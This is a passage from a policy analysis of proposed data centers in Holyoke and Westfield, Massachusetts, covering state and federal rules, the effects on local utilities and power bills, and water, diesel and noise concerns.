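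The threshold for expansions may leave another gap. If a company built a 24 MW data center and later added another 24 MW, neither step would exceed 25 MW, but the finished facility would total 48 MW. The state could close this gap by counting related phases together.

Servistar's campus would draw roughly 340 to 425 MW if it needs four to five times Westfield's peak demand, which is far above any of the thresholds. Even one of its ten buildings would probably exceed 25 MW, so the company could not avoid the order by building them one at a time.

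| Measure | Threshold | Chestnut River, by size | Servistar, by size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 658 | More than 25 MW | Not covered | Covered | In force |
| House energy bill | 20 MW or more | Barely covered | Covered | In negotiation |
| Senate energy bill, Section 3 | Applicants for the exemption | Probably ineligible for the exemption | Covered if it applied | In negotiation |
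| Howard's July amendment | 20 MW or more | Barely covered | Covered | Not law |
| Velis's amendment | 20 MW or more | Barely covered | Covered | Rejected |

Chestnut River would only just have met the bills' 20 MW threshold, and the company had said it could adjust the project. If it had reduced the data center to 19 MW, none of the three proposals with that threshold would have applied, even though the 1 MW difference is trivial for a city of Holyoke's size.

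### Whether the order protects a local refusal

"Unless a community says yes to a data center, we're saying no," Healey said when she announced the order. The order is weaker than the local veto her statement suggests.

The order changes very little in Holyoke, where zoning forbids new data centers even if the developer has every state permit. If a court struck down the ban, the order would give the city some leverage over a project larger than 25 MW, but none over one the size of Chestnut River's.

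The order should help more where zoning allows data centers "by right," meaning that a developer who follows the ordinary rules needs no discretionary local approval. Mayor Jon Mitchell told New Bedford's council in September that this was true in parts of his city. Without a zoning change, New Bedford might have had no good way to refuse a data center there. Under the order, it could at least decline to sign a community benefits agreement.

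Mitchell still asked for a ban. Derek Santos, who runs New Bedford's economic development council, had said in July that the city had no parcels close to the size modern data centers need. If he is right, any data center that fit there might well be under 25 MW, and only the ban would stop it.

It is also unclear who can agree on a community's behalf. The Massachusetts Municipal Association described the requirement as an agreement with the host community, while Pierce Atwood described it as one with "key stakeholders," which could include neighborhood groups, unions or other organizations. Under the broader wording, a developer might sign with some of these groups over the city council's objections, and the state's environmental justice office would decide whether that was enough. Healey's comments suggest she would not want that outcome, but a later governor might accept it.

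This could go wrong in a city like Holyoke, where Mayor Joshua Garcia and most of the council were on opposite sides of the Chestnut River project. If the data center had been 26 MW and Garcia had signed a benefits agreement, the company could have told the state that Holyoke had agreed, though the council would have disputed that. A city that wants to refuse a data center is therefore still better off with a zoning rule, and the order adds a useful second obstacle for large projects.

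Westfield may have more to gain, because its moratorium does not apply to Servistar's permit. If the company wins its appeal and gets the permit back, the state's conditions could become an important remaining check on the campus. Servistar's 2021 agreement with the city was about tax payments, so the company would presumably need a new one to meet the state's standards. That would give Westfield another chance to ask for what Flaherty wanted in 2021, such as firm commitments on jobs.

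This assumes that the order covers Servistar. It applies to data centers built after September 8, and Servistar has not started building. But Healey said that it would apply only to future projects, and Pierce Atwood found it unclear what that means in practice. A lawyer for Servistar could argue that a project with local approval from 2021 is not a future project. The better argument is probably that the order governs permits the state has yet to issue, regardless of when the developer first proposed the project.

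### Criticism of the order

A week after the order, Dwaign Tyndal, who has led the Boston environmental justice group Alternatives for Community and Environment, wrote in *AI data centers are coming for Massachusetts* that the order was an important step but not enough (Tyndal, 2026). He was broadly on the governor's side, and his group's policy director had welcomed the framework in June.

In *Gov. Healey Data Center Executive Order Can Strengthen Energy Affordability Bill*, the Union of Concerned Scientists supported the clean energy rule but wanted the state to require a cumulative impact analysis, which adds a project's pollution to what residents already breathe and drink. The framework encourages developers to consider cumulative burdens, but a developer could do that by looking at a map and promising to be careful, which is much less than producing an analysis. For projects large enough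 to be covered, this may be the most important omission for a neighborhood like the Flats.

Backup generators are another gap. Green Energy Consumers Alliance complained that both the framework and the Senate's amendment would still let developers install fossil-fuel generators, including diesel ones. The order did not clearly fix this, because the framework it requires developers to follow asks for alternatives only where feasible. The administration could reply that a hospital or a bank needs its data center to keep running through a long blackout, and that batteries may not last long enough. Howard's July amendment handled the problem better by giving operators until 2040 to replace the generators completely.

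The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental legal group, was more concerned about places that already have a data center. Its *Healey Executive Order Strengthens Data Center Safeguards, but Gaps Remain* (2026) called the order a step in the right direction that left existing harms unresolved. Adam Reynolds, one of the group's lawyers, told The New Bedford Light that Lowell might have had "a very different experience" if such safeguards had existed earlier. Healey declined to guess how the order would have affected Lowell's data center, and said only that community support was important. The order might not have affected some of the Markley Group's expansions, because it covers an expansion only if it adds more than 25 MW.

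Business groups have objected less than one might expect. Associated Industries of Massachusetts, or AIM, commented on the House bill rather than Healey's order, and asked lawmakers to balance protecting ratepayers against the state's hopes for artificial intelligence. Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor, argued in January that Massachusetts lacked enough power for data centers and other industries, and called for gas pipelines and nuclear energy. He noted that the state had 39 data centers, compared with Virginia's 665. Healey says she supports "all of the above" on energy sources, but her order requires data centers to match their electricity use with clean power or pay.

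The administration has not really answered a stronger business objection. Power prices already keep many developers out of Massachusetts, and requiring developers to pay for new clean generation as well could make large data centers uneconomic almost anywhere in the state. Tepper would presumably say that a project that cannot cover its own costs should not go ahead. That is reasonable, but it might exclude large data centers about as effectively as a ban, along with the jobs and tax revenue that the framework describes as benefits.

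### The January deadline

The House and Senate energy bills went to a conference committee in July, which is supposed to agree on a single text. By late November the top negotiators were warning that the talks could fail, according to *‘We’re at a sensitive moment’* (Wolman, 2026). Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill* also described slow negotiations. The bills cover much more than data centers, including the state's energy efficiency program, so a disagreement about another issue could keep the data center provisions from passing.

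The session ends on January 5, 2027. Unless both chambers pass a bill from the committee by then, the sponsors will have to start again in the new session. The governor's order and the 2024 law that created the exemption would stay in force.

That would leave the pause's legal basis somewhat uncertain. The Legislature created the exemption, and a company that met the size, jobs and investment requirements might ask a court to make the state consider its application. The Senate's bill would strengthen the administration's position by explicitly allowing it to refuse applicants that do not meet its conditions.

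The same bill could also reopen the exemption fairly soon. Howard's amendment gives the economic development office 60 days after the law takes effect to issue emergency regulations. If the Senate's language passes at the deadline and Healey signs it promptly, the rules could be ready by about mid-March. Healey has not said when her administration will start taking applications again.

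## Power supply and power bills

Residents in both cities worried that a data center would raise their electric bills. Chestnut River's project in Holyoke probably would not have raised them much, as long as the company's contract covered the cost of everything the city's utility had to buy to serve it, but nobody has published such a contract. In Westfield, Servistar says its campus would not affect other customers' costs. That is plausible for the cost of the city's own wires, but not for costs in the regional power market.

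### How a data center affects bills

A utility may need new lines, transformers or a substation to serve a data center. If the data center does not pay for them, the utility's other customers have to.

The utility may also have to buy power for the data center. It pays for the electricity itself and for capacity, which means paying power plants to be available when demand is high. It also pays to use the region's high-voltage lines, and that charge depends on how much power its customers draw during the peak hour of each month. If the utility charges the data center less than all this costs, its other customers make up the difference.

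A data center can also raise power bills in other cities. In New England's wholesale market, the most expensive power plant needed at a given moment generally sets the price paid to every plant. Extra demand can bring a costlier plant into use, which raises the price for every utility buying power at that moment.

If the data center closes early, the utility may still owe money for equipment or for power it agreed to buy.

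A data center can also lower bills. Much of what a utility spends, such as on maintaining poles and repaying debt, stays about the same when it gains a customer. If the new customer pays more than it costs to supply its power, the surplus helps cover those expenses. Holyoke Gas & Electric's newsletter, *Leading the Way...to a Carbon-Free Future* (2025), told customers late that year that a data center "can yield long-term ratepayer and tax-base benefits."

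### The two utilities

The estimates below assume a load factor of 80 percent, meaning a data center's average draw is 80 percent of its maximum. Holyoke's 2023 sales figure comes from Holyoke Gas & Electric's *Annual Report of Holyoke Gas and Electric Department*, a filing with the state. Its 2025 generation and cost figures come from the utility's *Annual Report 2025*. Westfield's sales and cost figures come from Westfield Gas & Electric's 2024 state filing.

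| | Holyoke | Westfield |
|---|---|---|
| City's peak demand | 75 MW | 85 MW |
| Electricity sold in a year | 374,000 MWh | 352,000 MWh |
| Utility's own generation | 189,000 MWh, hydroelectric | None reported |
| Spending on purchased power | $17.0 million | $23.0 million |
| Spending on other companies' transmission | $5.1 million | $8.1 million |
| Proposed data center | 20 MW | 340–425 MW |
| Data center's yearly use | 140,000 MWh | 2.4–3.0 million MWh |
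| Data center's use compared with the utility's sales | 37% | 680–850% |

If Chestnut River's servers ran at full power all year, they would use 175,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), equal to 47 percent of Holyoke's electricity sales. Servistar's range comes from The Shoestring's estimate.

### Chestnut River in Holyoke

The local grid was the easiest part of supplying power. Benjamin Marshall of Chestnut River told The Shoestring that a substation near the mill had 25 MW of unused capacity, and that Holyoke Gas & Electric had built it when the city expected economic growth. A 20 MW data center would fit within that capacity and help pay for equipment that other customers have presumably been paying for.

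The 25 MW figure comes from the company, though, and the capacity could be used in other ways. In 2025, Holyoke Gas & Electric connected new equipment with a combined rating of about 14 MW, including electric car chargers. That equipment will rarely all run at once, but the city's demand is growing. With only 5 MW left at that substation, the utility might have had to expand it sooner.

A bigger problem was that the utility had no surplus hydropower for the mill. Holyoke's dam and canals generated about half as much electricity in 2025 as the city uses in a year. Chestnut River could have called its supply local hydropower only if the utility assigned it some of the existing output and bought replacement power for its other customers.

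The data center could raise bills even if it paid the same rate as other customers. Hydropower now equals about 50 percent of Holyoke's sales. With the data center added, the same hydropower would cover only 37 percent, and the utility would have to buy the additional power at market prices. If it averaged the costs across its customers, households would pay more whenever market power cost more than hydropower. Chestnut River's promise of a dedicated agreement was valuable because the utility could charge the company separately for that power.

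The agreement would also have had to cover transmission. Holyoke Gas & Electric paid $185.28 for each kilowatt of peak demand in 2025, up 20 percent from the year before. At that rate, if the data center drew its full 20 MW during the peak hours, it would add about $3.7 million a year, roughly doubling the utility's net cost for regional transmission. That net cost is what remains after subtracting the money the utility receives for its own lines and its savings from batteries, solar panels and local dams.

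Holyoke's large industrial customers paid an average of 11.2 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in 2023. By a rough calculation, the data center would have paid about $15.7 million a year at that price, with 2.6 cents per kWh going to transmission. To protect other customers, the remaining 8.6 cents would have had to cover energy, capacity and local costs.

Westfield's utility paid about 6.5 cents for each kWh it sold in 2024. If Holyoke could buy power at that price, the data center would contribute about $2.9 million a year toward local costs. But Westfield's average includes older contracts, and power for a new customer might well cost more.

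For each cent per kWh that the utility undercharged the data center, it would lose $1.4 million a year. Spreading that loss evenly over all other electricity use would add about $28 a year to the bill of an average Holyoke household, which uses about 7,500 kWh annually. If the utility failed to charge the data center for any transmission costs, the same household would pay about $75 more a year. These increases would be noticeable, but a competent contract could avoid them.

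The city's ordinary rates would not necessarily have done so. Under Holyoke Gas & Electric's *General Service Electric Schedule*, the price falls from about 17 cents to 13 cents per kWh as a customer's use becomes larger and steadier. Steady users need less equipment for each kWh they buy, so this makes sense for a factory, but it is riskier for a customer that would increase the city's electricity use by more than a third. The utility also offers new businesses without a special contract a 10 percent discount for three years, which would be hard to justify for a data center.

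### Holyoke's experience in 2025

Holyoke's electric load rose about 6 percent in 2025. Holyoke Gas & Electric attributed this to the weather, a new cannabis facility and a large data center, which was probably the university computing center. The utility spent $3.8 million (29 percent) more on purchased power than in 2024, while its revenue from electricity customers rose by only about $1.6 million.

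Low water in the river contributed more to this than the data center did. It cut hydroelectric output by 17.5 percent, or about 40,000 MWh. The increase in load was probably a little over half that amount, and only part of it came from the data center. Market prices also rose.

The utility appears to have absorbed most of the extra cost. Operating income from its electric and telecommunications business fell from $13.8 million to $7.4 million, while a $40.4 million reserve for stabilizing rates stayed the same. The utility could absorb such costs for a year or two of low water, but not indefinitely for a data center that paid too little.

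### If the Holyoke project had closed

If Marshall was right about why the substation had room, Holyoke has already built for demand that did not arrive. Chestnut River would have used some of that idle capacity, so if it had closed early, the city probably would not have been left paying for a large new substation.

Power contracts were the larger risk. Holyoke Gas & Electric buys some of its power years ahead to keep prices stable. If it had done this for the data center and the company then closed, the utility would have had to sell the power at the market price. It could have made a profit, but if the price had fallen by 2 cents, it would have lost about $2.8 million a year until the contract ended.

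The utility's standard contract for large industrial customers offers only limited protection. The contract sets rates through 2028 and includes a charge based on the customer's highest half-hour of demand in each billing period, so a customer that uses little energy still pays for its peak (Holyoke Gas & Electric, 2025). But a data center that has shut down has no peak to bill, so the utility would also need a minimum charge or a deposit.

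### Servistar's supply plan

Servistar planned a private substation for its Westfield campus. The substation would draw power from two 115,000-volt Eversource lines that cross the site, then lower the voltage to 34,500 for a loop serving the ten buildings, according to The Shoestring. The campus would use about ten times as much power as a 30 MW Boston facility that the newspaper described as the largest data center in the state.

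The campus's exact power demand is uncertain. Servistar's documents list a computing load of 18 to 42 MW, apparently for each building, which would total 180 to 420 MW for the campus before cooling. A single building drawing 34 to 42 MW would add load equal to 40 to 50 percent of Westfield's peak demand.

Servistar does not yet have a grid connection. In February 2022, it withdrew from a study of the grid improvements the connection would require. Westfield Gas & Electric would have to complete a new study on Servistar's behalf through ISO New England, which operates the six-state power grid, and then build a substation at Servistar's expense. Tom Flaherty, the utility's general manager, said in late 2025 that the study would take at least two years. By June 2026, he was estimating about five years for the study and substation together.

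### Servistar's claim about other customers

In a June update to the mayor's office, Servistar called itself an "Independent Customer" of Westfield Gas & Electric, WAMC reported. It said that without a "direct connection" to the utility's distribution system, it would have "no negative impact on existing customer electricity services or costs."

The claim is reasonable for neighborhood wires. A campus with its own substation would not overload the lines that serve homes, so the city would not need to expand them. Other customers would also be protected from the cost of the substation if Servistar paid for it in advance, but they could have to cover that cost if the city borrowed the money and Servistar failed to repay it.

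Even with a separate connection, Servistar might need the city utility to buy its power, or at least to let the company buy its own. Massachusetts lets customers of investor-owned utilities choose an electricity supplier, but city utilities generally do not have to offer that choice.

If Westfield Gas & Electric bought power for the finished campus at its 2024 average cost, it would spend about $155 million to $195 million a year. Transmission at the 2025 regional rate would add $63 million to $79 million. The utility's total electric revenue in 2024 was $57 million.

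Even if Servistar agreed to pay all its costs, the city would take a serious credit risk. One month of power and transmission would cost $18 million to $23 million, or about 32 to 40 percent of the utility's yearly electric revenue. If the company stopped paying, the utility could owe more than it could easily raise from its 18,000 other customers. The utility would need cash in advance or a guarantee from a large bank or technology company. Servistar's partners have had trouble financing the project, so their own promise to pay would not be enough.

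In its own comparison, Westfield Gas & Electric put a typical household's gas and electric bills for 2025 at $3,101 in Westfield and $4,904 in the Springfield area. The difference helps explain why Westfield residents would not want to risk higher rates.

Buying power separately would protect Westfield Gas & Electric from most of this, but the campus could still affect the wholesale market, where the utility buys its own power.

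### Regional prices

Data centers have already raised prices in PJM, the grid that stretches from Delaware to Chicago. Green Energy Consumers Alliance put the cost at tens of billions of dollars, citing coverage of PJM's capacity auctions. PJM serves about 67 million people, so every $10 billion is about $150 a person, though businesses pay part of it.

Such estimates usually compare an auction's actual result with a calculation that leaves out data centers. They are good evidence that demand raised prices, because the calculation can hold the supply of power plants constant. They are less reliable about the long run, because high prices also encourage companies to build plants or keep old ones open. PJM has also bought capacity for forecast demand, so customers can pay for capacity meant for data centers that open late or not at all.

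By contrast, large loads "have not yet materialized in New England at scale," according to ISO New England's *Large Loads Integration Key Project*, an online account of its work on the issue. The grid operator still expects they could require special procedures to keep the system reliable. Green Energy Consumers Alliance says the region's high prices have kept data centers away, but warns that more could come as cheaper places fill up.

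Both cities' rates are probably still too high to attract a boom like PJM's. Adam Winstanley, the developer who gave up on a Westfield site, told The Shoestring that operators typically look for power at 5 to 10 cents per kWh. Holyoke's rate for large industrial customers was 11.2 cents, just above that range. Westfield's large industrial customers paid nearly 18 cents in 2024, before refunds.

The projects' effect on power prices also depends on their size. New England's demand peaks at roughly 25,000 MW in a hot summer. Chestnut River would have added less than 0.1 percent to that peak, too little to change wholesale prices noticeably. Servistar would add 1.4 to 1.7 percent, which might make little difference in most hours but could raise prices considerably when the grid was nearly out of cheap power.

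New England may be more sensitive to new electricity demand than its small number of data centers suggests. The Shoestring described the grid as constrained mainly by a shortage of generation, which a data center's private substation would not fix. If several campuses of Servistar's size opened before new power plants did, PJM's experience would be a much better guide to what New England could expect.

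Holyoke would be better protected than Westfield from an increase in market prices. It owns its hydroelectric plants and has shares in two nuclear plants, Millstone and Seabrook, so it buys less power on the market. Westfield reported no generation of its own, although long-term contracts may protect it for a while.

A ban in either city would have little effect on regional power prices. If Servistar built its campus in another New England town, Westfield's utility would pay almost the same wholesale prices, and the city would receive none of the tax payments.

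### The federal order of June 18

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, is considering who pays. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the country's six regional grid operators, including ISO New England, to justify their rules for large users of electricity or change them. It cited concerns that these users were not connecting to the transmission system efficiently (FERC, 2026). In the orders, FERC also claimed exclusive jurisdiction over rates in this area, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

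In its New England order, FERC was concerned that the region's rules did not do enough to keep large loads from shifting costs onto other transmission customers, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment of Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's summary. FERC was also concerned that the rules lacked an adequate process for studying and connecting large loads. At about the same time, Servistar was promising that nobody else would pay.

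ISO New England, the grid operator, could defend its rules or propose new ones. According to a presentation to the region's market participants (NEPOOL, 2026), FERC would be less likely to impose its own rules if ISO New England wrote reasonable ones first.

The operator chose to write them. FERC gave it a 90-day delay on August 14, and on November 13 the operator filed proposals covering all five areas FERC had identified. FERC has not announced a decision on the proposals.

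The rules that matter most for household bills are regional and federal. In a July report to FERC, ISO New England (2026) argued that competitive markets were still the most cost-effective way to ensure enough supply. But ISO New England's *Update on ISO-NE compliance with FERC large and co-located loads order* (2026) acknowledged that data centers might need specific treatment. The law firm Day Pitney (2026) summarized two proposals in the report. Large new users would have to bring their own new generation, and ISO New England would leave them out when calculating how much capacity the region must buy.

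If this works, a data center would not push up the capacity price that everyone else pays. It could still raise energy prices, depending on how often its new plant ran and what fuel it used. ISO New England expects to file the detailed rules in 2027.

The proposal resembles Governor Healey's "bring your own clean energy" policy, but her test is annual, while the grid operator needs a plant available when demand is highest. A gas plant might meet only the grid operator's requirement, and a solar farm only the governor's. Servistar would probably have to meet both, at considerable expense.

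New England will also hold its capacity auctions closer to the time it needs the power, instead of years in advance. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) approved the change in March, and the first of the new auctions will take place in 2028, according to ISO New England's *ISO-NE files 1st phase of capacity auction reforms with FERC*. Later auctions should reduce the risk of buying capacity for data centers that never open. This risk matters in the region because Servistar's project has been pending since 2021.

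### State rate rules and city utilities

The state's proposed protections for ratepayers would probably not bind either city's utility. The House energy bill would require each "electric company" to have a data center tariff, subject to approval by the state Department of Public Utilities.

Massachusetts normally treats city utilities and electric companies as different categories. In a February memo about annual filings, the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities (2026) gave separate instructions to electric companies and to "municipal lighting plants," the legal term for utilities like Holyoke's and Westfield's. InsideLowell's *Rep. Elliott & Rep Hong Data Center Amendment Powers Through House* likewise described the tariff as a duty of electric distribution companies. The House could have named city utilities to include them, but it did not. A court or the department could read the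 definition more broadly, but that seems unlikely.

An earlier version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #30 to H5151*, would also have applied only to a "distribution company". It would have barred such a company from raising household rates because of data centers of 10 MW or more. The version that passed protects businesses as well as households, but it raised the threshold to 20 MW.

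Senator Velis's rejected amendment also targeted distribution companies. It would probably not have controlled what the utilities in Holyoke and Westfield charged, even though both cities are in his district.

Holyoke Gas & Electric files its rate schedules with the state, but the city controls the rates. The utility values that independence. In its 2025 annual report, it wrote that city utilities had historically been "largely exempt" from regulation by the state's energy and environmental office. It was also opposing draft rules on heating, transportation and energy efficiency that might narrow that exemption. It would probably oppose a state data center tariff too, even if it agreed that data centers should pay their own costs.

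Some state rules would still apply because they regulate the data center itself, whichever utility serves it. These include the House bill's renewable electricity requirement and the governor's order, including its Ratepayer Protection Fund, although Chestnut River's project was too small for the order to cover.

FERC's rules could also apply in Westfield, because Servistar wants to connect to the regional transmission system. They might not have applied to Chestnut River, depending on the size threshold the commission approves.

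In practice, each city would have to protect its customers through its contract with the developer. The contract could require the data center to pay for new equipment before the utility orders it, and to pay the actual cost of its energy, capacity and transmission. It could also set a minimum payment, require enough collateral to cover early closure, and reward the data center for using less power during peak hours. Holyoke Gas & Electric already rewards other customers for doing this and uses batteries to reduce peak demand. It saved about $2.1 million in 2025 by reducing the load it had to serve from the grid.

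Holyoke's councilors would have some influence over such a contract, because the council approves the mayor's nominees for the utility's three commissioners. But commissioners serve six-year terms, and only one seat comes up every two years, so the council could not quickly replace them if it disliked a proposed contract.

Residents might not see the contract terms, either. The utility has refused to release records about the Lincoln Laboratory supercomputer, and it could try to keep a commercial customer's contract confidential too. The city could require the utility to publish at least the minimum payment, the collateral and the method for passing on costs. Residents could judge the effect on their bills better from those terms than from a company's promise to cover its own costs.

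## Water, air and noise

The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that opponents of the Holyoke data center all worried about water pollution. People in both cities also worried about diesel exhaust and noise. Chestnut River's project was probably small enough for ordinary permit conditions to control most of these problems, but the company gave conflicting accounts of how much water it would use. Servistar's campus could do much more harm, and Westfield's Planning Board approved it in 2021 before anyone had designed its cooling system.

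### How data centers use water

With evaporative cooling, water carries the servers' heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. The operator has to keep replacing what evaporates. It also has to drain some of the remaining water to the sewer, because minerals build up in it.

In a closed loop, the same water circulates through sealed pipes. If chillers and fans release the heat into the outdoor air, the building loses very little water. This method uses more electricity than a cooling tower, especially in summer, and the fans make noise.

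The term "closed loop" can mislead. Some data centers recirculate water through sealed pipes indoors but cool it with an evaporative tower outside, which can use a great deal of water.

US data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water for on-site cooling in 2023, according to the Great Lakes-St. Lawrence Regional Body's *Data Centers and Thresholds Overview*. Divided by their electricity use that year, this is about 2,300 gallons a day per megawatt of steady demand. The average includes many buildings that use almost no water. Removing all the heat by evaporation takes about 390 gallons per megawatt-hour, and draining might add a third, for a total of about 12,500 gallons a day per megawatt.

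The table applies these rates to both projects at full power. Servistar's range assumes 36 to 42 MW per building, the output of the twelve generators that would carry each building's full load.

| | Gallons a day per MW | Chestnut River, 20 MW | Servistar, 360–420 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heat removed by evaporation | 12,500 | 250,000 | 4.5–5.3 million |
| US average, 2023 | 2,300 | 46,000 | 830,000–970,000 |
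| Developer's statements | | "Little to no municipal water"; also 250,000 | 4,000 |

### Chestnut River's two answers

Benjamin Marshall told WAMC that closed-loop cooling would let the Holyoke project use almost no city water. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported an estimate of 250,000 gallons a day, which Marshall called preliminary.

A 20 MW data center would need the larger amount of water if it ran at full power and relied on evaporative cooling. The company may not have chosen a cooling system yet, or its closed loop may have been only the indoor half of the system. Either way, residents had good reason to doubt the claim that the data center would use almost no water.

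Even 250,000 gallons a day might not have strained Holyoke's supply. At the state's conservation standard of 65 gallons per person per day, that would serve about 3,800 people, a tenth of the city's population. Marshall said Holyoke Water Works had told the company that the system could handle far more. That is plausible, because a century ago Holyoke had about 60,000 residents and many more working mills. But Councilor Michael Sullivan exaggerated when he told the Ordinance Committee that the data center would not affect the water supply "at all," and the crowd booed him.

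At that rate, roughly 60,000 gallons of wastewater a day would have gone down the drain, carrying concentrated minerals and the chemicals that operators add to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. Protesters worried about towns downstream on the Connecticut River, and this wastewater would have been the main thing to regulate. A closed loop cooled only by fans would have produced very little of it.

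Cooling towers can also spread mist. Eileen Castle, 82, lives next to the Markley data center in Lowell and fears that mist from its towers could carry Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, according to RTL Today's *Noise, fumes, dust, and water mist* (2026). Markley says it tests its water for the disease twice a year. New York City, which has had deadly outbreaks linked to cooling towers, requires more frequent tests.

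Mayor Joshua Garcia pointed out that the university computing center, known as MGHPCC, had run since 2012 without harming the city's water supply. That record is reassuring about a small data center, but Chestnut River's might have used more power and a different cooling system. An MGHPCC article put the center's power use at about 5 MW, a quarter of what Chestnut River wanted. The center also gets water from a system that served the old paper and textile mills.

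Remy Burnham, an environmental scientist who joined the June rally, told WAMC that rural communities with new data centers were finding high levels of PFAS in their drinking water. Burnham also said that little science had been published on this so far. Data centers could be a source, since some refrigerants and fire-suppression chemicals count as PFAS under broad definitions. But a high reading near a new data center is weak evidence that it caused the contamination unless the water was also tested before it opened.

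### Servistar's 400 gallons

The Westfield News reported that, at a hearing on October 5, 2021, Servistar's civil engineer projected that each Westfield building would use 400 gallons of water a day, or 10 gallons for each of its 40 employees. Two weeks later, the paper reported, Erik Bartone told the board that the 400 gallons also covered cooling. The first calculation leaves no water for cooling, so at least one of these statements was wrong or very approximate.

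The figure could still be nearly right if Servistar used air cooling. Paul Corey, another Servistar partner, said that newer systems used air and that a sealed system would need only a little extra water. Westfield's cool climate suits this approach. But when board member Philip McEwan asked the company to commit to a limit, Corey said it could not. Bartone said engineers had not designed the cooling system, and the company would not pay for building designs until the city had approved the project.

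That is normal for a developer, but it left a very wide range of possible water use. If Servistar or a later owner chose evaporative cooling, the campus could use nearly twice as much water as all of Westfield's residents, assuming 65 gallons each. If the 400-gallon figure was right, Servistar could have accepted a cap several times higher without giving anything up.

Corey also said the cooling system would probably contain glycol, an antifreeze he described as biodegradable. The two common types, ethylene glycol and propylene glycol, both break down, but ethylene glycol is much more poisonous. The board would need to know which type Servistar planned to use, and how much.

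### The aquifer

About 35 of the Servistar site's 162 acres lie in a Zone II, the state's term for land that feeds a public well during long, heavy pumping with no rain. A spill there could reach the city's drinking water. The Westfield Planning Board found that Servistar would leave all of this land and the land right next to it undisturbed.

Building only outside Westfield's water protection district would protect the water, but it may also spare Servistar some regulation. Under a city ordinance, when a property lies partly in the district, the stricter rules cover the whole property if the owner builds inside the district. Servistar could probably keep those rules from applying to its generators and fuel tanks by building only on the land outside it.

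Westfield has reason to be careful because PFAS contamination forced the city to shut down wells, and it later installed filters. The main suspected source is firefighting foam from the Air National Guard base at Barnes airport, which is next to the Servistar site.

In 2021, the board asked how Servistar would put out fires. Bartone said that offices and loading docks would have a water system and that the server halls would use an inert gas to cut off oxygen. But he also mentioned manufacturers switching to "biodegradable, low-impact chemicals," which sounds more like a chemical agent than an inert gas such as nitrogen. Some chemical agents are fluorinated. The city could settle the matter by requiring Servistar to use only nitrogen or argon.

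Diesel is the other hazard. Each building would have 13 generators, each with a tank of 6,500 to 13,000 gallons, for a campus total of 845,000 to 1.7 million gallons. Bartone expected the tanks to be near the smaller size. They would have double walls and electronic leak monitors. Richard Salois, an alternate board member, noted that someone would still have to fill them with a hose, and Servistar agreed to add containment around the tanks. This was a useful change because a spill during refueling is probably more likely than a leak through both walls.

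### Why data centers have backup generators

If the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running until generators start. Most large data centers use diesel generators because they start quickly and their fuel is already on site.

Massachusetts allows these engines to run only during emergencies and for maintenance and testing. MassDEP's *Environmental Justice (EJ) Fact Sheet* on Markley describes tests of about five minutes a week for each generator, plus two hours once a year. In nine years, the Lowell site never lost power or needed its generators for an extended period. Markley is a "synthetic minor source," meaning it accepts operating limits that keep its emissions below the level for a major polluter. To add generators, it needs state approval of an air quality plan, and the public has 30 days to comment on the state's proposed decision.

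Servistar planned to run its generators for an hour a week, which makes a large difference over a year.

| | Markley, with the eight generators it has applied for | Servistar, all ten buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 27 | 130 |
| Testing per generator | About 6 hours a year | 52 hours a year |
| Total running time for tests | About 170 generator-hours a year | 6,760 generator-hours a year |
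| Diesel storage | 71,000 gallons allowed before its expansion request | 845,000–1.7 million gallons |

Boston 25 News' *25 Investigates* reported Markley's diesel storage limit. One Westfield building could hold more than that amount. If Servistar tested its generators one at a time, one would be running for 130 of the 168 hours in a week.

The engines emit carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles (soot). Federal standards let a new emergency diesel of this size emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, and 0.2 grams of particles, per kilowatt-hour. If all 130 Servistar generators ran at full load for an hour a week, they could emit about 150 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, three times Massachusetts' 50-ton threshold for a major source. Operators often test at lower loads, so actual emissions would probably be much lower. Still, Servistar might have to shorten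 its tests or buy cleaner engines to get the kind of permit Markley has.

Chestnut River did not say what backup power it would use. A 20 MW data center might need eight 3 MW generators. If tested on Markley's schedule, they would emit about a ton of nitrogen oxides and less than 70 pounds of soot in a year without outages.

Damian Pitt, a researcher at the VCU Wilder School in Virginia, found that a large cluster of data centers can emit more pollution in a year than a natural gas power plant. This is a reasonable concern for ten large buildings in Westfield, but it has little relevance to one mill in Holyoke.

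Most of the pollution from a typical data center comes from the power plants that supply it, as the American Lung Association's *SOTA 2026 Data Center Factsheet* (2026) points out. Holyoke has no surplus hydropower, so Chestnut River would probably have caused gas plants elsewhere in New England to run more. A ban does not prevent this if the company builds in another New England city.

### Diesel or gas in Westfield

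Accounts of Servistar's backup power differ. According to a 2021 article on the Westmass Area Development Corporation's website, natural gas would fuel it. The planning documents that The Shoestring reviewed place diesel generators along each building but also mention natural gas generators in separate accessory buildings.

The board almost certainly approved diesel generators for the data center buildings. On October 19, 2021, just before the vote, Bartone described 13 diesel generators per building. He said Servistar had wanted gas, but engineers objected that a gas generator takes 45 seconds to start. This was a fairly weak reason, because batteries can usually cover a gap of that length. A better reason is that a gas pipeline could fail in the same emergency as the grid. Bartone expected to run gas lines to the buildings anyway and perhaps switch to gas when the diesel engines wore out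 after 12 to 15 years.

It is less clear whether the approval also covered the gas generators in the accessory buildings. City Planner Jay Vinskey says the 2021 permit was for the project's first phase, so it may not cover everything in the campus plan. The gas generators were to be "2N redundant," meaning two full sets, each able to carry the load alone. If they were large enough to power the campus, Servistar or a buyer might be tempted to run them every day rather than wait about five years for a grid connection. Running them daily would require new state approvals and would affect air quality far more than using them only for backup.

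### The Virginia health study

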